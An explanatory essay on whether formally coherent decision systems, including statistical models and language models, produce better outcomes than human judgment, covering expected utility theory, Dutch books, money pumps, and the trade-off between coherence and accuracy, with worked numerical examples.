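# Do more formally rational decision systems produce better outcomes for people than human judgment?

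## What formal rationality is and what counts as a better outcome

A decision system is a person, a procedure, a machine or some combination of these that takes in information about a case and decides what to do. Examples include a doctor choosing a treatment, a points score that a bank uses to sort loan applicants, and a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) recommending how to rule on a claim. Economists, psychologists and philosophers often judge such systems by their internal consistency. They test whether the system's beliefs are free of contradictions, whether its probabilities add up, and whether its preferences avoid cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A system that passes these tests is formally rational. People often fail them, and engineers can try to build machines that fail them less. This raises the question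 of whether people would fare better if more formally rational systems made, or helped to make, the decisions that affect them.

The question has no single answer, because passing the tests of formal rationality does not guarantee a good outcome. Consistent beliefs can be false, consistent preferences can aim at something that nobody affected by the decision wants, and a sound decision has no effect if nobody carries it out. Whether an outcome is better also depends on who is judging it. A patient, a hospital and an insurer can agree on every fact about an operation and still disagree about whether it was worth doing.

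### The rules of logic, probability and preference

Psychologists have traditionally measured people against the rules of logic, probability theory and expected utility theory, which *The uses and abuses of the coherence* (Polonioli, 2015) calls the "standard picture" of rationality.

Logical consistency requires that a person's beliefs can all be true together. Someone who believes that every shop in town closes on Sundays and that the town's bakery will be open this Sunday breaks this rule. Probability theory extends this requirement to beliefs held with different degrees of confidence. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events will happen is the sum of their probabilities. These rules imply that both rain and wind tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain. A person whose probabilities break the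 rules is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together lose money whatever happens.

Bayes' rule covers what to do when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Among 1,000 people, 9 who are ill and 99 who are well will test positive, so a person who tests positive has a 1-in-12 chance of being ill. Someone who concludes from a positive result that the chance is 90% has ignored the base rate of 10 in 1,000.

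The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the rules for preferences in the 1940s. Their theory is about gambles, which are lists of possible results with a probability attached to each. According to LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a sure thing counts as a gamble, and so does a lottery whose prizes are themselves gambles. The theory has four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. A family comparing a flat near work with a flat near the grandparents can rank them or call them level, but "we can't compare them" breaks the axiom.
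- Transitivity: someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice prefers tea to juice.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who prefers £100 to £40, and £40 to nothing, can name a chance of winning the £100 that would be just as good as £40 in hand.
- Independence: mixing the same third thing, in the same proportion, into two gambles leaves their order alone. Someone who would rather have a week at the sea than a week in the mountains would also rather hold a one-in-ten raffle ticket for the sea than a one-in-ten ticket for the mountains.

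Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser obeys all four axioms if and only if some utility function, a number u for each possible result, reproduces the chooser's preferences when each gamble gets the score

expected utility = p₁ × u(result 1) + p₂ × u(result 2) + …

and the higher score wins. Expected utility is therefore the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over the results. The numbers have no natural zero or unit: doubling them all, or adding ten to each, leaves every choice as it was.

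Economists call results of this shape representation theorems. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, draws a practical consequence from the "if and only if". An examiner can check a system for consistency from its answers alone, without knowing how events turned out or what its objective ought to be. (Continuity is an exception, since it has no content for a finite list of options.)

Theorists do not all accept the four axioms as requirements of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many think that rationality constrains the judgments a person actually holds but does not require a judgment about every pair of options, as the completeness axiom does. The usual weaker requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that the missing preferences could be filled in without violating the other requirements, transitivity in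 particular. On that view, a doctor who declines to rank two treatments has done nothing irrational. A machine that has to return an answer for every pair satisfies completeness automatically, so doing so hardly counts in its favour.

The probabilities can also be interpreted in different ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel, while in later theories they are degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism allows either reading. In decisions about people, the probabilities are nearly always estimates. A person or a program estimates the chance that a particular defendant will miss a court date, and that estimate can be badly wrong even if every calculation based on it is correct.

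### One operation, two rational answers

A hypothetical patient can have surgery or wait. Surgery gives ten good years with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. Waiting gives seven good years for certain. One decision system maximises the expected number of good years, while another maximises the expected square root of that number, so each extra year counts for less than the one before. In the second system, the first year is worth 1 and the tenth about 0.16.

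| Objective | Surgery | Waiting | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 7 | Operate |
| Square root of years | 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.53 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | Wait |

Both systems obey all four axioms and use the same facts. Both would recommend surgery if it succeeded more than about 84% of the time, and waiting if it succeeded less than 70% of the time. Between those rates they disagree, and the patient can't choose between them by checking which is consistent, because both are. The choice depends on how much the patient minds the one-in-five chance of getting nothing.

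The square-root system is at least recognisably cautious, but the axioms would equally allow a system that consistently preferred fewer good years to more. Andrews argues that coherence in language models is "not sufficient for good behavior", because the beliefs and the utility function behind perfectly consistent choices could both be terrible. The everyday word "rational" blurs this distinction. Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, observe that heavy smoking is, in a purely descriptive sense, a rational means for someone whose goal is to get lung cancer. They attribute the oddness of saying so to a second, ordinary sense of "rational", in which the goal must also be worthwhile.

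### Weber's distinction and Hammond's

Sociologists recognized that good calculation need not bring good results long before anyone tested computers for this gap. The German sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* separates two ways in which an economy can be rational. Formal rationality is the extent to which people can, and do, express their economic affairs in numbers and calculate with them. Substantive rationality is the extent to which a given group of people is adequately provided with goods, as judged by some set of ultimate values. Weber considered the formal notion clear and the substantive one full of difficulties, because the values might be equality, a hierarchy of ranks, or the power of a state at war, and calculation cannot settle which to use.

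Weber's main example is money. It allows the most exact accounts, but producers who follow those accounts respond to what people can pay for, which may be far from what they need. A bakery can calculate the cost of every loaf to the penny while the hungriest people in town go without bread. The introduction to the English translation adds that exact calculation depends on wide market competition, which can itself make incomes more unequal. Weber's formal rationality is a looser idea than obedience to axioms, since a firm with exact accounts has it even if its directors prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But his distinction between how well a system calculates and how people fare under it applies to both ideas.

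The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond also distinguished two ways of assessing a judgment, in definitions quoted by Dunwoody (2009) in *Introduction to the special issue*. Researchers who study coherence test whether a person's judgments are consistent with one another and with a formal model such as Bayes' rule, whether or not they are accurate. Sometimes there is no fact to check them against. Researchers who study correspondence, or accuracy, test whether judgments match events, however the person arrived at them. In a companion article, *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, Dunwoody (2009) borrows an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Someone who gives an ordinary coin a 0.90 chance of heads and a 0.10 chance of tails is coherent, because the probabilities add up to 1, but inaccurate.

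Hammond argued that psychologists disagreed so sharply about human competence because people tend to look irrational by tests of coherence and well adapted by tests of accuracy. Research on base rates at least partly supports him. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people written descriptions of a man and asked whether he was a lawyer or an engineer. They found that changing the share of each profession in the group he came from had a minimal effect on the answers, which is an error by Bayes' rule.

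Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan (2005) instead let people learn from experience. Their subjects earned points by predicting which of two events would occur, with 200 rounds of feedback followed by 100 rounds without. Subjects who had seen stable base rates chose the event the base rate favoured in 56% of their predictions, against 37% for those whose base rates had varied. In a later experiment, subjects followed the base rate 69% of the time when doing so had produced 10% more correct predictions than following the other source of information, and 26% of the time when it had produced 10% fewer. So people do use base rates when they can see that doing so improves their predictions. The percentages do not show that the subjects gave base rates the weight that Bayes' rule would, and it is easier to learn from a game with instant feedback than from most real decisions, where the result may arrive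 years later or not at all.

Coherence and accuracy are both tests for beliefs, but decisions also depend on preferences. Polonioli reports the usual view that preferences can be consistent or inconsistent but not accurate, because there is no fact for them to match. Dunwoody therefore adds a third criterion, whether people attain their goals. Polonioli would go further and replace Hammond's terms, which later writers have used in several different senses, with a contrast between following rules and reaching goals. Schurz and Hertwig want to judge rules of reasoning by how often they succeed where they apply and how widely they apply. Success still has to be measured against some goal, and even Schurz and Hertwig accept that in ethics somebody has to say what is valuable in itself.

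### Four links from a rule to a result

For reasoning to lead to a good result, it has to be coherent and accurate, the objective has to be right, and the decision has to be carried out well. The surgery case can fail on any of these four conditions.

The hospital's software is incoherent if it puts the chance of success at 0.8 in one place and the chance of failure at 0.3 in another. Its advice then depends on which number the programmer happened to use, because surgery is worth eight expected years by the first, which beats waiting, but only seven by the second, which ties with it.

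The software's probabilities of 0.8 for success and 0.2 for failure are coherent, but they are inaccurate if surgeons at this hospital succeed only 60% of the time. Surgery is then worth six years, and patients who follow the advice lose a year on average. In some settings, accuracy is closely tied to coherence. Dunwoody's introduction cites Kathleen Mosier's work on modern airliner cockpits, which engineers have designed so that pilots achieve accuracy mainly through coherence. The tie is weaker in medicine, where many treatments based on theory and logic persist despite evidence against them, as Thomas Tape argues in the same collection.

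The objective is wrong if the system counts years of life when the patient cares more about pain, or if it optimises a proxy such as days until discharge, which the hospital can measure more easily than what the patient wants. Execution fails when the recommendation is right but the waiting list is eighteen months long, the surgeon disregards the advice, or the patient cannot take the time off work.

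An improvement at one link may not reach the patient, and a study that measures one link provides little evidence about the others. Patient decision aids, for example, are tools that help patients choose between treatments. According to Dunwoody's introduction, Shaffer and Hulsey (2009) found that most evaluations of these aids use criteria of coherence, and called for more that use accuracy. A patient gains something when her choice fits her stated values, but that fit doesn't show whether her expectations about the treatment were correct or whether she ended up healthier.

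### Better for whom, and by what measure

Suppose a hundred patients face the same choice between surgery and waiting. If all of them have the operation, eighty get ten good years each and twenty get none, for a total of 800 good years. If all of them wait, the total is 700. A hospital that counts total years will call surgery the better policy, but the twenty who get none would disagree. A health service might reasonably hesitate to gain the extra hundred years by leaving those twenty worse off, and an insurer may consider the cost of treatment first.

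Similar disagreements arise in every field where people compare human decisions with mechanical ones. Health is the natural measure in a hospital, but the same decision can be better for survival and worse for pain or independence at home. In criminal justice, outcomes can be measured by a defendant's days of liberty or by the crimes that concern the public. Public agencies count money, which is easy to add up, but Weber saw that people can easily mistake it for what it pays for.

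Researchers often fall back on error rates, which also need careful interpretation. Suppose two systems each make ten mistakes in a hundred decisions about whom to hold in jail before trial. One detains ten people who would have caused no trouble, and the other releases ten who go on to offend. The systems are equally accurate, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. The distribution of mistakes matters too, because ten wrongful detentions on one street are a different burden from ten spread across a city.

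No formula settles whose measure of a better outcome should count. Patients and defendants, the institutions that pay, and legislatures each have a different claim to decide. In much of the research, whoever designed the study chose the measure, often because it was the only one in the records.

### Three decision systems and three kinds of formal rationality

Comparisons of people with machines involve three decision systems. In the first, a person decides alone, combining the information in their head. Psychologists call this expert judgment, or clinical judgment in the older literature. In the second, called mechanical prediction, a machine decides alone, using a fixed formula or algorithm that gives the same answer for the same inputs. In the third, a machine supplies a prediction or recommendation as a decision aid, and a person makes the final decision and may override the machine.

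A result for one system does not carry over to another. If a machine errs in 10 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrides it in 20 of the 100, rightly in 5 and wrongly in 15, the pair errs in 20 cases, twice as many as the machine alone. A doctor who overrode only the machine's 10 errors would cut the errors to none, so only a study of the pair can show whether the overrides help or harm.

The machines are also rational in different senses. A fixed formula is consistent in that it has no noise, meaning unwanted variation between identical cases, but this is a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. Suppose a firm compares job applicants two at a time. If their experience differs by more than a year, the more experienced applicant wins. Otherwise, the higher test score wins. Ann has three years of experience and 90 points, Ben has four years and 80, and Cara has five years and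 70. The rule ranks Ann above Ben, Ben above Cara, and Cara above Ann. It gives the same results every time, but no utility function can reproduce them because they are not transitive. A formula that adds up points avoids this cycle, but its total is still neither a probability nor a measure of how good any result would be.

A trained classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones, usually produces something like a probability. It can choose an action only once somebody sets a threshold. If a person judges that missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, maximising expected utility means treating whenever 9 × p exceeds 1 × (1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability of illness. This puts the threshold at 0.1. Even if each classifier is consistent on its own, two that engineers train separately can contradict each other.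 They may give a patient a higher chance of returning to hospital within 30 days than within 90, although the 90 days include the first 30.

A language model can state probabilities, rank options and recommend actions, but nothing in the way it produces text ensures that these answers are consistent, so its formal rationality has to be tested by asking it questions. Andrews cites tests by Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and markedly fewer in models that did more reasoning before answering. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether the answers a model gives as a weather forecaster need to be consistent with those it gives in another role. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that telling a model to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its spending choices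 substantially less consistent.

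## What the theorems of rational choice guarantee

Showing that inconsistent answers harm anyone requires further argument. The two best-known arguments are the Dutch book, which concerns incoherent probabilities, and the money pump, in which a person with cyclic preferences pays to get back what she started with. Few people dispute the mathematics behind these arguments or the representation theorems, but there is disagreement about the premises that connect it to real choices and about how much anyone gains by obeying the rules.

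### Bets that lose whatever happens

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would willingly either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

Suppose A and B are runners in a race that cannot end in a tie. A forecaster gives A a 0.40 chance of winning and B a 0.38 chance, which add up to 0.78, but she gives "A or B" a 0.82 chance. A bettor buys an A ticket from her for 40p and a B ticket for 38p, and sells her an "A or B" ticket for 82p. Each ticket pays £1 if it wins, so he gains 4p whatever the result.

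| Winner | Bettor collects on A and B tickets | Bettor pays on "A or B" ticket | Bettor's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £1 | £1 | 4p |
| B | £1 | £1 | 4p |
| Anyone else | 0 | 0 | 4p |

Each bet was fair by the forecaster's own probabilities. If she had said 0.74 for "A or B", the bettor would have reversed every trade and made the same 4p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes, for each rule of probability, bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who breaks it. Someone whose probability for an event exceeds 1 will pay more than £1 for a ticket that returns at most £1. Someone who gives an event that is certain to happen a probability below 1 will sell a ticket for less than £1 even though it is sure to pay the buyer £1. In 1955, the mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if a person's probabilities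 obey the rules, no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices can make her lose for certain. The argument needs the converse because people would have no reason to obey the rules if doing so left them just as exposed to a sure loss.

Andrews uses the theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per pound staked. In the race, the bettor stakes £1 on each of three tickets and makes 4p, or about 1.3p per pound. The forecaster could remove this loss by moving each of her three probabilities by about 0.013. The guaranteed loss is therefore small when the probabilities are only slightly inconsistent, however wrong they are.

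A bettor can also exploit someone whose probabilities shift predictably. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.50 today, but expects her probability after tomorrow's barometer reading to average 0.60. She'll sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains for 50p, though she expects to value it at 60p tomorrow. With a suitable set of contracts, a bettor can turn that expected loss into a certain one. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues calculate the most that a bettor can take in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026). If D is the largest gap between a present probability and the expected later one, the limit is D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's initial wealth, or about 9% here.

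Concluding from these theorems that people ought to be coherent requires further premises. The forecaster must be willing to take either side of a bet at her stated price. Accepting one bet must not make her less willing to accept the next, and she must value money in proportion to its amount. Exposure to a guaranteed loss must also be a fault in her beliefs, even if nobody ever inflicts the loss.

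### Paying a penny for a cup of coffee you already have

The corresponding argument about preferences is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers the cup with less sugar to keep her intake down. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

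Suppose she starts with the one-lump cup. A seller offers to swap it for the three-lump cup, and she agrees. She then swaps that for the two-lump cup, and finally pays a penny to swap the two-lump cup for the one-lump cup. She now has the cup she started with and one penny less.

This version fails against anyone who looks ahead. If the drinker knows which offers are coming, she can see that she would accept the final trade, so swapping three lumps for two would leave her with one lump and a penny less. She prefers three lumps to that, so she makes the first swap, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

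*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a money pump meant to work even on people who look ahead. In a version from Gustafsson's book, the seller makes the drinker up to three offers, and the bargaining ends if she accepts one. He first offers to let her keep her one-lump cup for a penny. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for a two-lump cup, and if she refuses again, for a three-lump cup. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her one-lump cup for free. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers three lumps to one. Knowing this, she would accept the second, because she prefers two lumps to three. Her first choice is therefore in effect between one lump with a penny less and two lumps, and she pays the penny. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson raises the price to over a million dollars.

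The money pump works only if the drinker prefers one cup to another strongly enough to pay something for it, judges each offer only by what she can still get, and trusts herself to choose rationally later. She could escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer, but keeping that resolution would mean turning down a three-lump cup that she prefers. Gustafsson thinks this escape fails. He also claims to have compelling money pumps against anyone who violates completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

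Another response is to describe the options more finely. The drinker could say that "one lump when I could have had two" and "one lump when I could have had three" are different options, so her preferences no longer form a cycle. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports the worry that people could remove any cycle this way, and the transitivity axiom would then forbid nothing. The philosopher John Broome answers by adding a principle limiting which differences a rational person may care about.

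Sometimes the finer description of the options is plainly right. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) borrow a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes an apple when two are left in the basket but not when only one is left. He breaks the rule that adding an option should not reverse a preference between the others, but only if taking the last apple counts as the same act as taking one of two. An examiner who sees his choices but knows nothing about manners can't tell whether he is inconsistent or polite. So anyone who tests for consistency must first decide which options count as the same.

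### How preferences become numbers

The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show how to construct utilities from preferences that satisfy the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her ranking does not show how strongly she prefers one city to another. To find out, an examiner offers her lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she finds one exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

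This procedure uses each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Continuity guarantees that a matching lottery exists. Independence lets the examiner replace Bangkok with that lottery inside any larger gamble without changing the traveller's ranking. After enough replacements, every gamble reduces to a single chance of Cardiff, and completeness and transitivity let her put all the gambles in one order. She prefers the gamble with the higher chance of Cardiff, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

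The method assumes the chances are known. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption. His theory has states of the world (rain or no rain), consequences (dry or wet), and acts, which attach a consequence to each state. His main premises are these.

- The chooser has a complete and transitive ranking of all acts, including artificial ones that nobody will ever offer her.
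- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, her ranking of them depends only on the other states. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- How much she likes a consequence does not depend on the state in which she receives it.
- If she would rather win £10 on rain than on no rain, she would also rather win £1,000 on rain than on no rain.
- She can divide the states into events as improbable as the proof requires.

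Her choices then reveal her probabilities as well as her utilities. If she would rather have £100 if it rains than £100 if it doesn't, she treats rain as more likely than not. Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility function, fits all her choices.

This links beliefs to preferences, which the Dutch book and money pump arguments treat separately. As Andrews points out, a language model could have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them. It might put the chance of rain at 0.9, strongly prefer carrying an umbrella to getting wet, and still recommend leaving the umbrella at home.

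A representation theorem does not establish that people should obey its axioms. That requires a separate argument, such as the money pump or the plausibility of the axioms themselves. Gigerenzer (2019) notes in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not tell people to follow their axioms in any of the three editions of their book, whereas Savage did recommend his.

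### Coherent and wrong

Suppose rain falls on 30% of days. One forecaster says every day that the chance of rain is 0.9 and the chance of no rain 0.1. Another always says 0.32 for rain and 0.72 for no rain, which add up to 1.04. The first forecaster is coherent and the second is not. Statisticians often score forecasts by squared error, the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected squared errors on rain are

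coherent forecaster: 0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.57

incoherent forecaster: 0.3 × (1 − 0.32)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.32)² = 0.2104.

A forecaster who gives the same answer every day does best by saying 0.30, which gives her a score of 0.21. The incoherent forecaster's score is 0.0004 worse.

The coherent forecaster also does worse at betting. A bettor who knows nothing about the weather can take 4p a day from the incoherent forecaster by selling her one ticket on rain and one on no rain. He can't be certain of taking anything from the coherent one. But a bettor who knows the local climate can sell her a rain ticket every day for 90p and pay out £1 on the 30% of days when it rains. She loses an average of 60p a day by being wrong, fifteen times what the other forecaster loses by being incoherent.

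In a much graver example from Arkes and colleagues, a person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent because the two probabilities add up to 100%. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and failed to introduce a timely treatment programme, which by one estimate led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who gave a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not would be incoherent, but would have supported treatment.

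Reason and colleagues found that statistical models, too, can be more accurate yet less coherent. They call a model coherent if its present forecast matches the average of the forecasts it predicts it will make after receiving more data. Versions of a model called TabPFN made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight real datasets. Yet on all five datasets that involved sorting cases into classes, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent, by their measure, as a model that was generally less accurate.

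Incoherence still did damage when models had to choose which data to collect next. Statisticians have several formulas for making this choice, which all agree when a model is coherent. In one experiment, a simplified regression model using one of the formulas collected worse data than it would have by choosing at random. With another formula, the same model did almost as well as an exact Bayesian calculation. Across eight other approximate models, two of the formulas disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions. The harm from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was and was unrelated to how incoherent it was. These tasks were artificial and involved no people, but the results suggest that incoherence is more a sign of possible harm than a measure of it.

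### If nobody comes to collect

An incoherent person may never meet a bettor who can exploit her, and if she does, she can refuse to bet. She might even profit, since a bettor who reversed the trades in the race would hand the forecaster a certain 4p. This seems to provide an equally good argument for being incoherent, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls the "Czech Book". He replies that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones, so a coherent person can also make a certain gain if somebody offers one, and only an incoherent person is exposed to a certain loss.

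People may also learn to avoid these losses. Arkes and colleagues found no recorded case of anyone being drained of money through cyclic choices. They also report that when experimenters exploited another kind of inconsistency, people mostly stopped making the mistake, though they warn that few researchers have looked for such losses. But people need to see a loss to learn from it. Someone who loses money trading lottery tickets can see the loss, while a patient whose choice of operation depends on how the surgeon phrased the question may never find out that the wording mattered.

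Coherence can also require knowledge that nobody has. To be protected from all certain losses, a person must give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. If she is asked whether a 200-digit number is prime, the rules therefore allow her only 0 or 1. But if she has no time to work it out, a probability in between would reflect her evidence much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cases like this to question whether the price at which a person should bet is always a good guide to what she should believe.

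### Small worlds and impossible calculations

Savage confined his theory to "small worlds", in which the chooser can list every relevant state and every consequence of each act. This excludes chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, and even planning a picnic, since nobody can list everything that might happen at one. Gigerenzer argues that most important decisions, in medicine and finance for example, are more like the picnic, and that the axioms are not a valid standard for judging them.

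Thoma's own example shows that two coherent calculations can lead to different choices depending on which states they list. She imagines deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. Staying at home has a utility of 100, a year on a seaworthy boat 200, and a year on an unseaworthy one 20. If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, the expected utility of going is 110, so she should go. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that she runs out of money, which would reduce the utility of the year to 20 whatever the condition of the boat. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected utility of going falls to 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 20 = 92, so she should stay.

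James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, replies that a person may rely on a small world to the extent that she has good reason to think a complete analysis would give the same answer. Thoma suggests that she may sometimes rely on it even when the answers would differ, if the difference is small and the complete analysis would take too long. Either way, she needs a judgment about what the table leaves out that the axioms don't supply.

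Gigerenzer also objects to the amount of computation needed to check that preferences are complete, which requires comparing n(n − 1)/2 pairs of options. That meant 45 comparisons for the ten websites that existed in 1992, and around 10¹⁸ for the billion or so in 2016. But obeying the axiom can be far easier than checking it. A search engine that gives each page a score produces a complete and transitive ranking without comparing any pairs.

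Probabilities are harder. No known method always computes consistent answers in a manageable time for a large network of linked events, and Gigerenzer notes that the same is true of approximate answers. But "intractable" describes how hard the worst cases become as a problem grows, and particular cases can be easy. Gigerenzer's example of an intractable problem is a politician looking for the shortest tour of 50 American cities, which has about 3 × 10⁶² possible routes. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities, and proved it was the shortest, without checking the routes one by one.

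### When a cruder rule predicts better

Gigerenzer also defends rules of thumb on grounds of accuracy. A forecaster's expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far her estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much her estimates would change if she had seen a different sample of data. Noise, in this formula, is the randomness in events that no forecaster can remove.

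Suppose a clinic wants to know its patients' average recovery time after an operation. The national average is 10 days, and the clinic's true average, which is unknown, is 12. Individual recovery times have a standard deviation of 6 days. If the clinic uses the national average as its estimate, the estimate has a bias of 2 days and zero variance, so its expected squared error is 4. If the clinic instead averages the recovery times of n past patients, the estimate has zero bias and a variance of 36/n.

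| Past patients | Error using the national figure | Error using the clinic's own average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 |

With fewer than nine patients, the clinic does better by ignoring its own records.

Investors face the same problem on a larger scale. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of dividing money among assets according to their expected returns, their variances and how they move together. An investor with 25 assets has to estimate 350 numbers from past prices to use this method, but none to put an equal share into each asset. Gigerenzer cites research by DeMiguel and colleagues (2009) in which equal shares could bring better returns than Markowitz's method. Formulas that give every predictor the same weight also benefit from not having to estimate the weights. Gigerenzer also reports that a shop manager's rule, which assumes that any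 customer who has bought nothing for nine months won't buy again, predicted future purchases better than a complex statistical model did.

Gigerenzer's main example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two schools has more drop-outs, a person checks cues in order of reliability and decides by the first one on which the schools differ. Gigerenzer reports that in several studies this rule predicted as well as or better than multiple regression and some machine-learning methods. Part of the reason is that take-the-best seldom disagrees with a weighted sum of the cues. The computer scientist Özgür Şimşek examined 51 datasets and found that in half of them, at least 90% of comparisons met conditions under which the two give the same answer. In the remaining cases, the rule's lower variance can make it more accurate.

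These results are evidence against fitting complicated models to few data, not against coherence. A risk-averse investor with the same expectations for every asset maximises expected utility by choosing equal shares. Take-the-best can be represented with a utility function if every cue is a yes or a no, although Gigerenzer says that rules like it cannot. Weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on reproduce the rule exactly, because no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one.

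Other simple rules do break the axioms. The hiring rule that ignored small differences in experience ranked Ann, Ben and Cara in a circle. David Thorstad's *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes a car buyer whose choices can also go in a circle because she ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety. But if she counted every difference in price before comparing safety, she would buy the cheapest car even when a much safer one was only a few dollars more. Thorstad argues that people with limited time and memory often have to give up some coherence to judge or decide well. Collecting rules of thumb involves the same trade-off, since each new rule prepares them for more situations but makes it more likely that two of their rules will conflict. A spreadsheet can avoid both of the car buyer's problems by adding weighted scores for price and safety, but this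 is harder for a person in a showroom.

### Replies from the defenders of coherence

A Bayesian would approach the clinic's problem by combining the two averages. If she knew that clinics typically differ from the national average by about 2 days, and had records for four patients, she would give the clinic's own average a weight of 4/13 and the national average 9/13. Her expected squared error would be about 2.8, compared with 4 for the national average alone and 9 for the clinic's alone. So a coherent method can be as cautious with scarce data as a rule of thumb, and more accurate. But she needs a source for the 2-day figure, and if it is badly wrong, the weights will be too.

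Another reply to the objection that nobody will actually collect on these bets is that incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate, as Joyce argued in 1998. Inaccuracy is bad even for someone who never bets. Take the forecaster who said 0.32 for rain and 0.72 for no rain. Her squared errors on the two statements add up to 0.9808 if it rains and 0.1808 if it doesn't. If she had said 0.30 and 0.70, the totals would have been 0.98 and 0.18. She would have been more accurate in either case, and she could have worked this out without knowing the weather. When squared error is the score, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent rival that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set has such a rival. The difference in this example is 0.0008, though, and the argument depends on accepting a suitable way of scoring accuracy.

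People who can't be fully coherent may still gain by becoming more coherent. Thorstad cites work by Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona that extends the accuracy argument to such people, and work by Schervish and colleagues that does the same for betting losses. If the forecaster moves halfway to coherence, to 0.31 and 0.71, her errors fall whether or not it rains, and her guaranteed loss drops from 4p to 2p. Moving to 0.90 and 0.12 would also cut her guaranteed loss to 2p, but it would raise her expected squared error on rain from 0.2104 to 0.57. A program that trained itself only to reduce its guaranteed losses could make either move.

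Decision theorists can also use their theory to justify rules of thumb. Thoma distinguishes between using expected utility theory to make decisions and using it to judge them. If most people calculate badly and do better with something simpler, the theory could be a poor method for making decisions and still be the right standard for judging them. A clinic that uses the national figure until it has nine patients of its own is following a simple rule, but the rule is justified by comparing expected errors, which are 4 for the national figure and 36/n for a figure based on n of the clinic's own patients.

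Gigerenzer could answer that the clinic cannot make that comparison because it does not know it is 2 days from the national average. But he judges a rule by how well it predicts new cases, and that test estimates the rule's expected performance. The estimate is only reliable if later cases resemble the ones in the test. Both sides can accept a rule that occasionally contradicts itself if it does better on average. They still disagree about whether there is any reason to follow the axioms when nobody can estimate how well the competing rules will do.

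### What follows for outcomes

The accuracy argument supports repairing a system but not replacing it. A hospital can correct a doctor's probabilities from 0.32 and 0.72 to 0.30 and 0.70 and be sure of lowering the total squared error. It can't be sure of this if it replaces the doctor with a coherent program, because the program's probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, which are coherent but could have a larger error. To know whether the program is an improvement, the hospital has to compare both sets of predictions with what happened to patients.

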